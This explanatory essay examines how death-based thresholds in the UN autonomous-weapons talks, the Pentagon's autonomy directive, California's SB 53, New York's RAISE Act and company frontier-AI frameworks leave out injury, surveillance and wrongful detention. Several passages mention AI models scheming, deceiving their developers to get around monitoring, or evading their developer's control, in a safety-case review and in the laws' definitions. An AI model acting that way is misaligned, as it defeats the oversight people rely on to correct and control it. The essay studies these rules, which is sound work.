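# Non-lethal harms from autonomous systems that death-based AI risk rules leave out

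## What death-based rules count, and what they can leave out

Laws, company policies and international talks about artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons often measure the severity of a danger by how many people it could kill. But automated systems can also seriously harm people without killing them, such as by injuring a protester, tracking a person's movements, sending police to the wrong address or keeping someone in a cell. Rules based on deaths may cover these harms fully, partly or not at all.

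Suppose a sentry gun misreads its sensors and kills one person at a checkpoint. Suppose also that a face-matching program misidentifies a thousand people, and police lock each of them up for a month before anyone notices. All thousand survive, so a pure count of deaths records one for the gun and zero for the program. Zero is plainly the wrong measure of the program's harm, because the prisoners have lost 30,000 days between them, or about 82 years, which is longer than most lives. That sum does not prove the detentions are worse than the death, and many people would deny that a thousand lost months can add up to a lost life at all.

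A death-based framework is a law, policy or threat model (an account of how a technology might do serious damage) whose definition or threshold depends mainly on deaths. Many such frameworks also count serious injuries or property damage.

### Harms that people survive

Non-lethal harm is serious harm to a person who survives it: injury, disability, detention, loss of free movement, or coercion through surveillance. This definition excludes minor harms, such as a rude chatbot reply or a bad film recommendation, but includes the loss of an eye or a year in prison because of a false match.

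A less-lethal weapon is a weapon for subduing or dispersing people with a low risk of death, such as a rubber bullet, tear gas or a Taser. The older term, "non-lethal weapon", overstated the safety of these weapons. The newer term appears in the title of UN Human Rights' *United Nations Human Rights Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2019), which has chapters on testing, monitoring and medical assistance. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) explain that nobody can guarantee a weapon won't kill, because lethality depends mostly on how people use it. A household hammer can kill, for example, while high explosive may kill no one if soldiers aim it only at empty equipment. They therefore prefer the phrases "designed to be lethal" and "designed to be less lethal". The term "non-lethal harm" avoids this difficulty because it describes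 what happened to a person, so it includes paralysis caused by a rifle round but excludes a death caused by a rubber bullet.

Coercive surveillance is monitoring that leads to, or threatens, questioning, restriction of movement or detention. It includes a camera that alerts police when a particular person reaches a bus station so that they can turn that person back, but not a roadside camera that counts cars. Some critics would include much more. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), which argues for a treaty on autonomous weapons, treats the mass surveillance that AI-based weapons would probably require as a breach of the right to privacy in itself, because it is neither necessary nor proportionate.

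An automated detention decision is one in which software makes, recommends or triggers the choice to hold or release a person. The definition includes release because a jail program that sets a release date too late keeps a person locked up, just as an arrest would.

Severity is how bad a harm is for those who suffer it, regardless of how likely it is. Risk researchers do not always separate the two, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, does. It gives each AI risk a mean severity out of five and a likelihood of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030. The harm people suffer when they act on false beliefs scored 3.44 for severity and 12.8 percent for likelihood. Severity is also distinct from the number of victims, though writers on AI often include that number in it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls a risk "catastrophic" once it affects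 about a tenth of the world's population, so a thousand wrongful detentions would rank low on its scale, however bad each one is.

### What the machine does and what people do

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. "Engages" usually means attacks. This definition follows *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense directive that sets military policy on the subject. There are competing definitions, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes the lack of agreement as a critical gap. Some of the differences are small corrections. Lundgren and Wood, for instance, add "if properly functioning" so that a weapon stays regulated when it breaks down.

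Many of the machines that police and jailers use fall well short of this definition, so it helps to separate four degrees of involvement.

A machine acts alone when nobody can step in after activation. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of a next-generation air-to-air missile. A commander authorises the attack and an operator launches the missile. After launch, it looks for a target with a computer-vision algorithm, and no one can overrule it.

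A machine acts under supervision when it selects and engages targets itself but a person can stop it. The US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended ships since 1980, can work this way. An operator normally controls it directly, but can switch on an automatic mode when more missiles or aircraft approach than a person can track. In that mode, the gun engages them faster than a person could.

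A machine recommends when it proposes an action and a person decides. For example, jail software might rate a new prisoner and print "detain" or "release" for an officer to sign.

A machine that only flags draws attention to someone without proposing anything further. For example, camera software might mark a passer-by as a possible match for a wanted person. The Pentagon directive would class a weapon that only points out targets to its operator as "semi-autonomous", as long as the operator chooses what to attack.

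A machine with a low degree of involvement can still play a large part in the outcome. Lundgren and Wood treat autonomy as a matter of degree that can vary between functions. They think it far less troubling for a machine to track a target that a human has identified than for a machine to find the target and hand it over. The same reasoning applies to policing, where a machine's flag determines whom the police look at and every later human judgement starts from that choice.

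Requiring a human to approve an attack also guarantees little. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, wants the American military to adopt more autonomy, while Human Rights Watch wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Yet both distrust easy assurances about human involvement. Horowitz would drop the phrase "in the loop" because it implies continuous human oversight that even conventional weapons lack. Human Rights Watch warns that operators who do not understand why a system picked a target may be unable to catch its errors before force is used.

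Many of the systems behind real injuries, arrests and detentions are not fully autonomous, so a fair account of a case has to state what the machine did and what people did. Otherwise, readers may blame a "robot" for an officer's decision, or blame the officer without knowing that software had already narrowed the options to one name.

### Why deaths became the usual measure

Deaths are easy to count because death does not come in degrees. Injuries range from a bruise to blindness, and detention can last from an hour to a lifetime, so anyone counting them must first choose a cut-off and defend it.

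Governments also record deaths routinely, but they record survivors much less well. *Nonfatal Firearm Injuries by Intent in the United States* notes that Americans often describe gun violence by the deaths in the national vital statistics, more than 100 a day. To study survivors, the researchers had to use hospital discharge records. Crime data are a poor substitute for counting people who survived a shooting. *Assessing Differences in Measurement of Nonfatal Firearm Crime* compared two FBI reporting systems and found that about 87 percent of the nonfatal gun crimes in the older one involved no victim with injuries consistent with a gunshot wound.

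The resulting gap can be very large. Fatal Encounters, a crowdsourced American database, lists police shootings only if someone died. *On the challenges associated with the study of police use of deadly force* cites local studies in which 15 to 50 percent of police shootings were fatal, and reports that the database held about 5,000 shooting deaths over five years. The database would therefore omit about 5,000 nonfatal shootings if half of all shootings were fatal, and about 28,000 if 15 percent were. In some of these shootings, every shot missed and nobody was hurt, but no national data showed how many.

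Such gaps can distort comparisons as well as totals. *Factors associated with police shooting mortality* warns that fatal cases are not a random sample of deadly-force incidents, and criticises ranking police agencies by fatal cases. An agency whose officers shoot often, but near a good trauma hospital, could rank better than one whose officers seldom shoot. Less-lethal weapons can make this problem worse. If a police force replaces some of its bullets with rubber ones, its death count may fall while the number of people it injures rises.

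A death is harder to dispute than a claim of intimidation or psychological injury, but its cause may still be disputed. *Association of Legal Intervention Injuries With Race and Ethnicity* describes well-known faults in the official American counts of deaths caused by police. Two federal programmes rely on voluntary reports, and the people who certify deaths often fail to identify police involvement. *The Guardian* built its own database because there was no comprehensive one. There are no reliable figures for injuries caused by police.

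Death-based rules also have a moral basis. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, calls the right to life "the supreme right" because every other right depends on it. Human Rights Watch notes that states may not suspend it even in a public emergency. Death is also permanent, while a prisoner can go free and sometimes win compensation. Governments can agree quickly that a mass killing is a catastrophe, even if they would argue for years over when surveillance becomes abuse.

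For these reasons, people default to counting deaths when nobody has specified a measure of harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives an example. Outside reviewers were examining a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, in which Google DeepMind argued that an AI model was incapable of scheming. They found no definition of "severe harm" in it, so they wrote one. They consulted New York's RAISE Act, which by their summary refers to death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or over a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident. They also consulted a British government scale whose "severe" level begins at 101 deaths. They settled on more than 100 deaths, thousands of casualties or a billion dollars of economic impact.

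This approach was reasonable, and it covers injury and financial loss as well as death. But it still leaves out the thousand people wrongly imprisoned, and would leave out ten thousand, because none of them died, "casualties" ordinarily means the killed and wounded, and a month of a person's life has no obvious monetary value.

Some definitions count harm without deaths. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives two examples of catastrophe, several million fatalities or severe disruption of the global social and political order. *The AI Risk Spectrum* includes AI surveillance that could put hundreds of millions of people under authoritarian control. In both, harm to survivors counts only if it affects enormous numbers of people or occurs amid worldwide upheaval.

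### Definition, threshold and scope

A rule leaves a harm out by definition when it covers only other kinds of harm. If a law defines a serious AI incident as one that causes death or bodily injury, a camera network that stops residents from leaving their town has not caused a serious incident under that law.

A threshold excludes harms that are too small or too dispersed to meet it. For example, if a law applies only when a single event injures at least 50 people, it would not cover police drones that blind one person in each of 200 cities.

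A rule leaves out a harm by scope when it exempts the user or the setting. For example, a treaty that forbids armies to use self-targeting guns in war would not stop a prison from installing the same guns on its walls.

The Pentagon directive shows why these need separate checks. Its definition covers "lethal or non-lethal" force. Horowitz describes non-lethal systems as exempt from the extra review by senior officials that some autonomous weapons must pass, but the text exempts only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, meaning equipment. A military robot that picked out people and fired rubber bullets at them would seem to need the review. The directive's scope, however, is limited. It binds only the Department of Defense and excludes unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system, so it doesn't cover the same robot in a sheriff's department or any detention program.

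A harm can also be left out for two reasons at once. Since 2014 most diplomacy on autonomous weapons has taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where states have concentrated on armed conflict and the law that governs it, international humanitarian law. Policing falls under human rights law. Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024) objects to this emphasis on armed conflict and points out that police use weapons, lethal or less lethal, almost exclusively against people. A police robot that maimed a demonstrator would be marginal to the CCW talks both because it was used in policing and because the negotiators' working description of the weapons refers to "loss of life".

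Different omissions need different fixes. If a rule applies only to incidents with at least fifty victims, adding "serious injury" to its definition still leaves out an incident that injures three people. Lowering the threshold to one doesn't help people in police custody if the rule binds only armies. Whether an omission needs fixing at all depends on whether another rule covers the people left out. Legislators may have good reason to keep a statute on rare disasters short and leave false arrests to the courts, and human rights law already applies in peace as well as war.

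## The UN talks and the word "lethal"

The UN talks on autonomous weapons have had the word "lethal" in their title for almost a decade. The UN's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) records that in November 2017 the members of the CCW agreed that a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), made up of their own delegates, would discuss emerging technologies "in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". The word began to matter when the group tried to describe the weapons a future agreement would regulate, because delegates had to decide whether the description should include machines that blind or cripple people without killing them.

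The 18 December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* would prohibit weapons whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit. It also calls for human judgement and control over the use of LAWS, and for a way to deactivate them in time. But these provisions apply only to LAWS. Even the ban on systems that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, a standard the Red Cross once tried to quantify, covers a machine only if it qualifies as a lethal autonomous weapon system.

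### How the wording changed

The group's Chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, revised a draft between rounds of comments. The July 2024 version, which the campaign group Article 36 (2024) annotated, described a weapon system that "can select and engage a target" after activation.

In September 2025 the Chair tried to define "lethal". Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, which a disarmament group published after the session, gives two versions from that period. The earlier one read "Lethal refers to the capacity to cause death to a person", and added that a system still fit the description even if its users only destroyed objects or injured people. The later version dropped the definition and the examples, and kept only the point that using a system without loss of life did not exclude it from the description.

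The December text restored the examples but not the definition. Its opening sentence described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target while no human operator steps in. Three subparagraphs followed:

- Under A, a system still counted if a human operator had set the parameters of its targets.
- Under B, it still counted if someone used it without loss of life, "such as to damage or destroy objects or to cause injury".
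- C allowed for later changes to the description, including the exclusion of some types of system.

Apart from the name, nothing in the December opening sentence required a system to be able to kill, so a lawyer could have argued that the description covered a machine that fired only stun rounds.

That argument became much harder in 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists further drafts from 5 June, 7 July, 31 August and 3 September, and the group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September. The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes paragraph 25 of the report in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The paragraph describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technology "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention, and to do so "in a way that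 results in loss of life". The Chair had added the ability to kill to a definition in 2025 and then removed it, but it returned in the paragraph's opening sentence.

The final paragraph kept its three subparagraphs, and the Chair explained the first two a few hours before adoption, according to a machine-made UN transcript. Subparagraph A now has two sentences. The first includes systems for which people have only specified a set of potential targets or their characteristics. The second excludes systems when the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets, such as, in the Chair's example, a particular formation they had identified. So the description covers a drone sent to find and hit any truck of a certain type, but not one that a commander sends against a known column of trucks. Subparagraph B still includes systems that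 could kill but are not used to kill. Türkiye's delegate summarised subparagraph C as leaving the description open to future understandings.

### The argument over the word

Varella's list of states that wanted to keep "lethal" in 2025 includes China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States. They argued mainly on procedural grounds that the CCW's members had given the group a mandate on lethal systems, so its text had to be about lethal systems.

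Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Panama, Switzerland and others thought the word "lethal" unnecessary. They replied that international humanitarian law does not sort weapons by lethality, and that autonomous weapons can also injure people and destroy objects. They added that lethality is an effect of using a weapon, so it cannot define a type of weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross leaves the word out of its definition, which, like the Pentagon's, depends on what a weapon can do by itself after activation (ICRC, 2026).

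The mandate argument explains why the group could not easily drop the word, but not why it was chosen in the first place. Varella suspects that some states wanted to prolong the debate so that treaty negotiations would never start, and points out that the supporters of "lethal" are the most heavily militarised states and their allies. That may be true of some of them, but states with large arsenals also own more equipment that a broad description might cover unintentionally. Czechia, for example, worried in 2026 that the text might cover air and missile defences, which shoot at incoming weapons rather than at people.

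The dispute reached a critical point on 31 August 2026, the first day of the group's last session. The UN (2026) transcript of that afternoon is also machine-made and rough in places, but the positions are clear. South Korea again proposed adding either "with lethal force" or "causing death to a person" to the opening sentence. It said this would not upset the compromise because subparagraph B would not change. Australia agreed that the addition would only clarify that a system must be capable of lethal force, and that B would still cover uses that killed nobody. The United States, which had suggested the same thing earlier, supported the addition, and France said it could accept it. The Chair put "with lethal force" into a new draft the same afternoon and told delegates he needed the phrase to get consensus.

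Panama's delegate objected, asking whether the text would still cover an autonomous weapon if the civilian it attacked lost a limb but did not die. Panama also asked what "lethal force" meant, since humanitarian law does not define it. Cuba saw a conflict with the paragraph on unnecessary suffering, because a system can cause such suffering without being lethal. Switzerland wanted the supporters to name what they were trying to exclude. Austria, Nigeria, Peru and the United Arab Emirates thought the phrase contradicted, or might contradict, subparagraph B. Brazil suggested replacing it with "physical force", and Switzerland suggested just "force", which the United States said it could be open to.

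Panama's example is less damaging than it sounds, because subparagraph B covers a rifle that causes someone to lose a leg. Senegal asked the harder question of whether the group should exclude autonomous systems merely because they lack lethal force. The Chair answered that B covered them, but this overstated B's scope. B applies to a system that could kill but did not on a given occasion, and a device that can only injure never meets the opening sentence.

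The phrase "lethal force" might have served people who survive an attack better. The Chair compared it to a criminal-law term for force that a reasonable person would expect to cause death or serious bodily injury. Niger's delegate thought the group could decide for itself whether the phrase included serious injury. Under either reading, a weapon likely to blind people might have qualified. Russia preferred to speak of lethal consequences, but the Chair resisted because nobody knows the consequences of an attack until afterwards. The final wording, "in a way that results in loss of life", is nevertheless closer to Russia's idea and does not allow serious injury to count as lethal.

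### Capability, not outcome

Taken literally, the new wording makes a weapon a LAWS only when an attack results in death, so nobody can classify it until it has fired. Pakistan had warned of this on 31 August, when it said it would struggle to support language about consequences.

Shortly before adoption, the Chair addressed the problem by recording an understanding that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement. Under this reading, whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, regardless of its designers' intent or its main function. He also recorded that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on design or primary function. A machine that can shoot and kill people therefore still fits the description when its users aim it at tyres, or when everyone it hits recovers.

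China had wanted the opposite rule. It proposed covering only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". This would exclude, in its example, a device that lights up or marks targets on a battlefield and might, in extreme circumstances, hit and kill someone. The Chair replied that armies often use weapons for purposes their designers never intended. His example was the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which turned out to be extremely effective against tanks.

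The Chair's reading is sensible, but he gave it orally, and the text it interprets is provisional. He called paragraph 25 a "working characterization". Türkiye, the only delegation to speak after him, did not dispute his reading but said that the group's text created no new legal obligations. A government that dislikes the reading can later argue that it never agreed to it.

The group also set no minimum probability of death, so it is unclear which less-lethal weapons paragraph 25 covers. Rubber bullets and tear-gas canisters sometimes kill, and as Lundgren and Wood argue, nobody can guarantee that a weapon won't. The paragraph covers many less-lethal weapons if any realistic possibility of death is enough, but few if death has to be a normal result of using the weapon as intended. The Chair's refusal to consider design or main function supports the broad reading. But that reading would also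 cover China's battlefield lights, and several governments accepted the text because they understood it to be about weapons that kill.

### A rifle, tear gas and a camera

Three machines show where the gaps are. The first is an army drone with a rifle that finds and shoots people matching a profile, with no human operator. Paragraph 25 covers it because it can kill, and subparagraph B keeps it covered even if it only wounds. The second sentence of subparagraph A excludes it if soldiers pick the specific person or group it will attack, whether or not anyone dies.

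If a police force flew the same drone over a march, the CCW would not cover it (proposals for armed police drones already exist). The treaty originally applied to wars between states. A 2001 amendment extended it to civil wars but expressly excluded "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots". The December draft of the LAWS text included a bracketed phrase limiting the description to the CCW's scope. Deleting "lethal" would not close this gap, because even a deadly police drone falls outside that scope.

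The second machine is a drone that detects a crowd and releases tear gas on it by itself. Whether paragraph 25 covers the drone depends on where the unsettled boundary is drawn. A launcher that fires heavy canisters at head height can kill, while a nozzle that sprays gas in the open air is much less likely to, though gas can be fatal in an enclosed space. A manufacturer would presumably claim that its product could not cause loss of life, but the Chair's understanding gives a reviewer some grounds to disagree. When police use the drone, however, it is outside the CCW for the same reason as the rifle drone.

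The third is a checkpoint where cameras compare faces with a watchlist and a gate stays shut when the software finds a match. Guards then take the person away. No weapon is present and nothing engages a target in the military sense, so the checkpoint falls outside the definition. It would fall outside the Red Cross definition too, even though that one does not mention lethality. During the August debate, Ireland mentioned surveillance assets as a form of targeting that involves no force, and Australia did not think the text aimed to cover systems that only supply information to a weapon.

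The checkpoint's cameras could, however, come within paragraph 25 if someone connected them to an automatic gun. Sari argues that "operating together" is looser than the earlier "functionally integrated", and that a sensor or piece of software might now count as part of a weapon system merely because it can feed a target to one. Even then, the rules would concern the gun, so they would not help a person whom the guards lock up because of a false match.

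So the long argument over "lethal" matters a good deal, though only for the fairly small class of weapons that can hurt people but cannot kill them and are used by parties to an armed conflict. France was right to tell the group that a system outside the description is not in a legal void, because humanitarian law governs every weapon in war. A soldier who uses an autonomous stun weapon on civilians breaks the law whatever the GGE calls the weapon. But the additional measures written for autonomy, such as limits on how long and over how large an area a weapon may operate, would not apply to it.

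### Three rules that handle non-lethal force differently

Governments have agreed on rules for non-lethal force before, including in the CCW. States adopted its Protocol IV in October 1995, and it entered into force in 1998. The Protocol bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye with corrective lenses, and it forbids parties to transfer them to anyone. It protects people from an injury regardless of any risk of death, which shows that the CCW is not limited to deadly weapons.

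But the Protocol covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, a design test that the Chair refused to apply to LAWS. It excludes blindness caused as a side effect of legitimate military lasers, such as those that soldiers use against optical equipment, and lasers that only dazzle people temporarily remain lawful. The victim's loss of sight must also be irreversible and leave a visual acuity worse than 20/200, measured using both eyes. Somebody with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet from an object to see what most people can see from 200. A person who loses one eye but keeps good sight in the other does not meet that standard.

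Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, whether riot control agents are allowed depends on the setting. The convention defines them as chemicals that rapidly cause sensory irritation or disabling effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. Its parties undertake not to use them "as a method of warfare", but may use them for "law enforcement including domestic riot control". Police may therefore spray a gas on their own citizens that an army may not spray on enemy soldiers. One reason is that troops cannot tell at once whether they are being attacked with tear gas or nerve gas, and might respond with something worse. That concern carries little weight when police use the gas in a city street, but the gas is no less harmful to the people there.

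Using the tear-gas drone as a method of warfare is therefore already illegal, with or without a human operator, so soldiers would lose little protection if paragraph 25 excluded it. The drone is most likely to injure demonstrators, and neither treaty protects them, because the Convention permits the gas and the CCW does not apply. They have to rely on human rights law and their own country's rules for the police.

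The third rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a national policy. Sari (2026), a working paper on target selection, cites the version of 25 January 2023 as the American definition. The directive's opening provisions, which the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) reproduces with commentary, apply to every stage from design to use. The directive covers both lethal and non-lethal force, with a narrow exemption for non-kinetic force against equipment that would include jamming an enemy drone's electronics.

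In Geneva, the United States supported adding "lethal force" to the international description, but its own armed forces follow a directive that has no such limit. A military robot that fires rubber bullets would seem to need senior approval under the directive, yet it might not count as a LAWS under the international description. The directive is weaker in other respects, because the department it binds can rewrite it. Still, it shows that a large military can define autonomous weapons without reference to death and continue to build them. The directive requires review of the weapons it covers but does not prohibit them. Several delegations in Geneva likewise said that describing a weapon as a LAWS under their text would not ban it.

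### The 2026 Review Conference

After the September report, the next decision was up to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November 2026. In an August working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had called the description in paragraph 25 essential and said states must not weaken it or reduce its scope. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) welcomed parts of the final report, but said that Russia, the United States and others had weakened it. The organisation counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations.

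In October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed a mandate to negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of the two years. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that a group of seven countries had asked for a draft within one year.

The conference adopted neither plan. The CCW decides by consensus, which in practice lets any one member block a decision. Talks ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November, and *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened overnight. A "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and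 "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed by half past three. The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts will work on this instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots said the decision would delay prohibitions on autonomous weapons that target people. It had counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

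The new mandate again covers lethal autonomous weapon systems, so states that want to keep the word "lethal" can repeat the earlier procedural argument. Subparagraph C allows the experts to revise the description, and Brazil's "physical force" or Switzerland's "force" would extend it to weapons that injure but cannot kill. Under the consensus rule, a single government can block either change.

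## California's SB 53 and the thresholds AI companies set

California's law on the most powerful AI models counts serious injuries as well as deaths, unlike the Geneva description of autonomous weapons, and it also counts property damage. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required safety tests, yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down promptly, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

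SB 53 doesn't ban any models, but it requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and they may not punish safety staff who warn the authorities. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, explains why the state starts by collecting evidence from companies and checking their claims. AI changes so quickly that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. If the definition of catastrophic risk leaves out a harm, SB 53 doesn't require companies to look for it, but the omission doesn't make the harm legal.

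### The definition, clause by clause

The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. This definition alone excludes most of the software that police and jailers use, such as face-matching programs and jail risk scores, because each does one job and needs a tiny fraction of that computing power.

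SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. On the natural reading, the dead and the injured count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough.

The statute does not define "serious injury", and it counts serious injuries and deaths equally, so a person who loses both eyes counts as much as a person who dies. It does not count loss of liberty. Its thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage work out to $20 million a person, though legislators probably never meant that as a price.

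The statute also does not define "a single incident". An explosion is plainly one, but it is much less clear whether a faulty update that injures 51 people in 51 cities over a month is one incident or 51.

The model must also do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it;
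- evade the control of its developer or user.

*California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, shortens the four offences to "serious crimes". That phrase is too broad, because kidnapping and false imprisonment are also crimes in California but are not on the list.

The definition has three exclusions. Information from a model doesn't count if the public could already get it in much the same form from another source. Harm from a model combined with other software doesn't count if the model made no material contribution. Risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" don't count either. An illegal federal programme could therefore still count, but a developer has to judge the risk in advance, usually long before any court rules on whether the programme is legal. The exemption doesn't cover state and local police.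 Under a separate clause, no part of the act applies where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

### Whether unlawful detention could count

In the earlier example, police jail a thousand people for a month because of false matches. If the matching software were a frontier model, an officer would still make each arrest, so there would be human oversight, at least on paper. The arrests would happen separately. False imprisonment is not one of the crimes the law lists, and all thousand people would come out physically unhurt.

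The lack of physical injury is the biggest obstacle, because the statute has separate requirements for the model's conduct and the resulting harm. Even if California added false imprisonment to its four crimes, a month in a cell would not qualify, because the harm would still have to be death, serious injury or lost property.

Some detentions could meet the conduct test indirectly. Seizing a person by force usually involves an assault, so a robot that grabbed people without supervision might qualify, as might a cyberattack on a prison's locks or records. A model that escaped its operators' control and then issued false arrest warrants would also qualify, because the clause on evading control doesn't require any particular crime. But in each case the event counts as catastrophic only if more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, for example in a fire behind locked doors. The detention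 itself doesn't count toward that threshold.

The argument for including psychological injury is stronger. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk refers only to "serious injury", whereas its rule on urgent reports refers to "serious physical injury" and its list of reportable incidents refers to "bodily injury". Courts often presume that legislators use different words to mean different things, and SB 53 directs courts to construe it liberally. Severe trauma from a long wrongful detention might therefore qualify. But a court could also decide that "injury" means only physical injury, because the definition focuses on weapons and murder.

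The property threshold is even less likely to apply. If each detainee lost $5,000 in wages over a month, more than 200,000 people would have to be detained for the total to exceed $1 billion, and a court might not count wages not yet earned as property.

SB 53 has a much lower threshold for some reportable incidents. If a developer loses control of a frontier model, or if someone steals or tampers with its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), one death or bodily injury is enough. The developer then has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. False arrests alone would not require a report, however many there were, because the definition of these incidents covers only death and bodily injury.

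SB 53 requires developers to report one kind of incident even if nobody is hurt. This is when a model deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The definition also affects whistleblowers. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a violation of the act, or a substantial danger to the public "resulting from a catastrophic risk". This wording probably wouldn't protect a safety engineer who told the attorney general that a model was sending innocent people to jail. The engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in force.

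### New York's version

New York almost adopted a higher threshold than California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compared the original act with SB 53 and listed "100+ deaths" for New York and "50+ deaths" for California. Its table leaves out injuries, so a reader who relied on it would wrongly conclude that SB 53 doesn't count them.

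Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition almost word for word, including "serious injury", the four crimes and the exemption for lawful federal activity. An unlawful detention therefore falls outside New York's definition for the same reasons.

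New York's law differs from California's mostly in enforcement. Developers in New York must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, and they can be fined up to $3 million for each repeat violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California. From 2028, New York's new AI office must also publish yearly reports that include any updates it recommends to the law, which could include a different definition of harm. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has since become the third state with a law of this general type.

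### What the companies count

The states borrowed much of this approach from the companies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, traces it to September 2023, when Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework for potentially catastrophic risks. Eleven others followed, and GovAI describes their frameworks as a foundation for both SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

OpenAI now has two thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI calls this document the foundation of its approach. In May 2026, the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to show how it complies with the new laws. This second document sets a far lower threshold of "greater than 50 fatalities" or a billion dollars of property loss from a single incident.

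The newer framework drops the serious injuries that SB 53 counts. This probably has no legal effect, because OpenAI introduces the figure with "including" and says elsewhere that the framework covers catastrophic risks as California defines them. But the omission is an odd slip in a compliance document, and an employee who relied on that sentence alone would plan only for deaths.

xAI moved towards the statute. In August 2025 xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) concentrated on attacks that could cause more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. Four months later xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) took in catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, among other risks. The company's next version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dates from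 30 June and gives particular attention to malicious use and to users who circumvent a model's safeguards.

Anthropic's first policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports with external review. Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with SB 53, and the law's definition binds the company whatever threshold its own policy sets.

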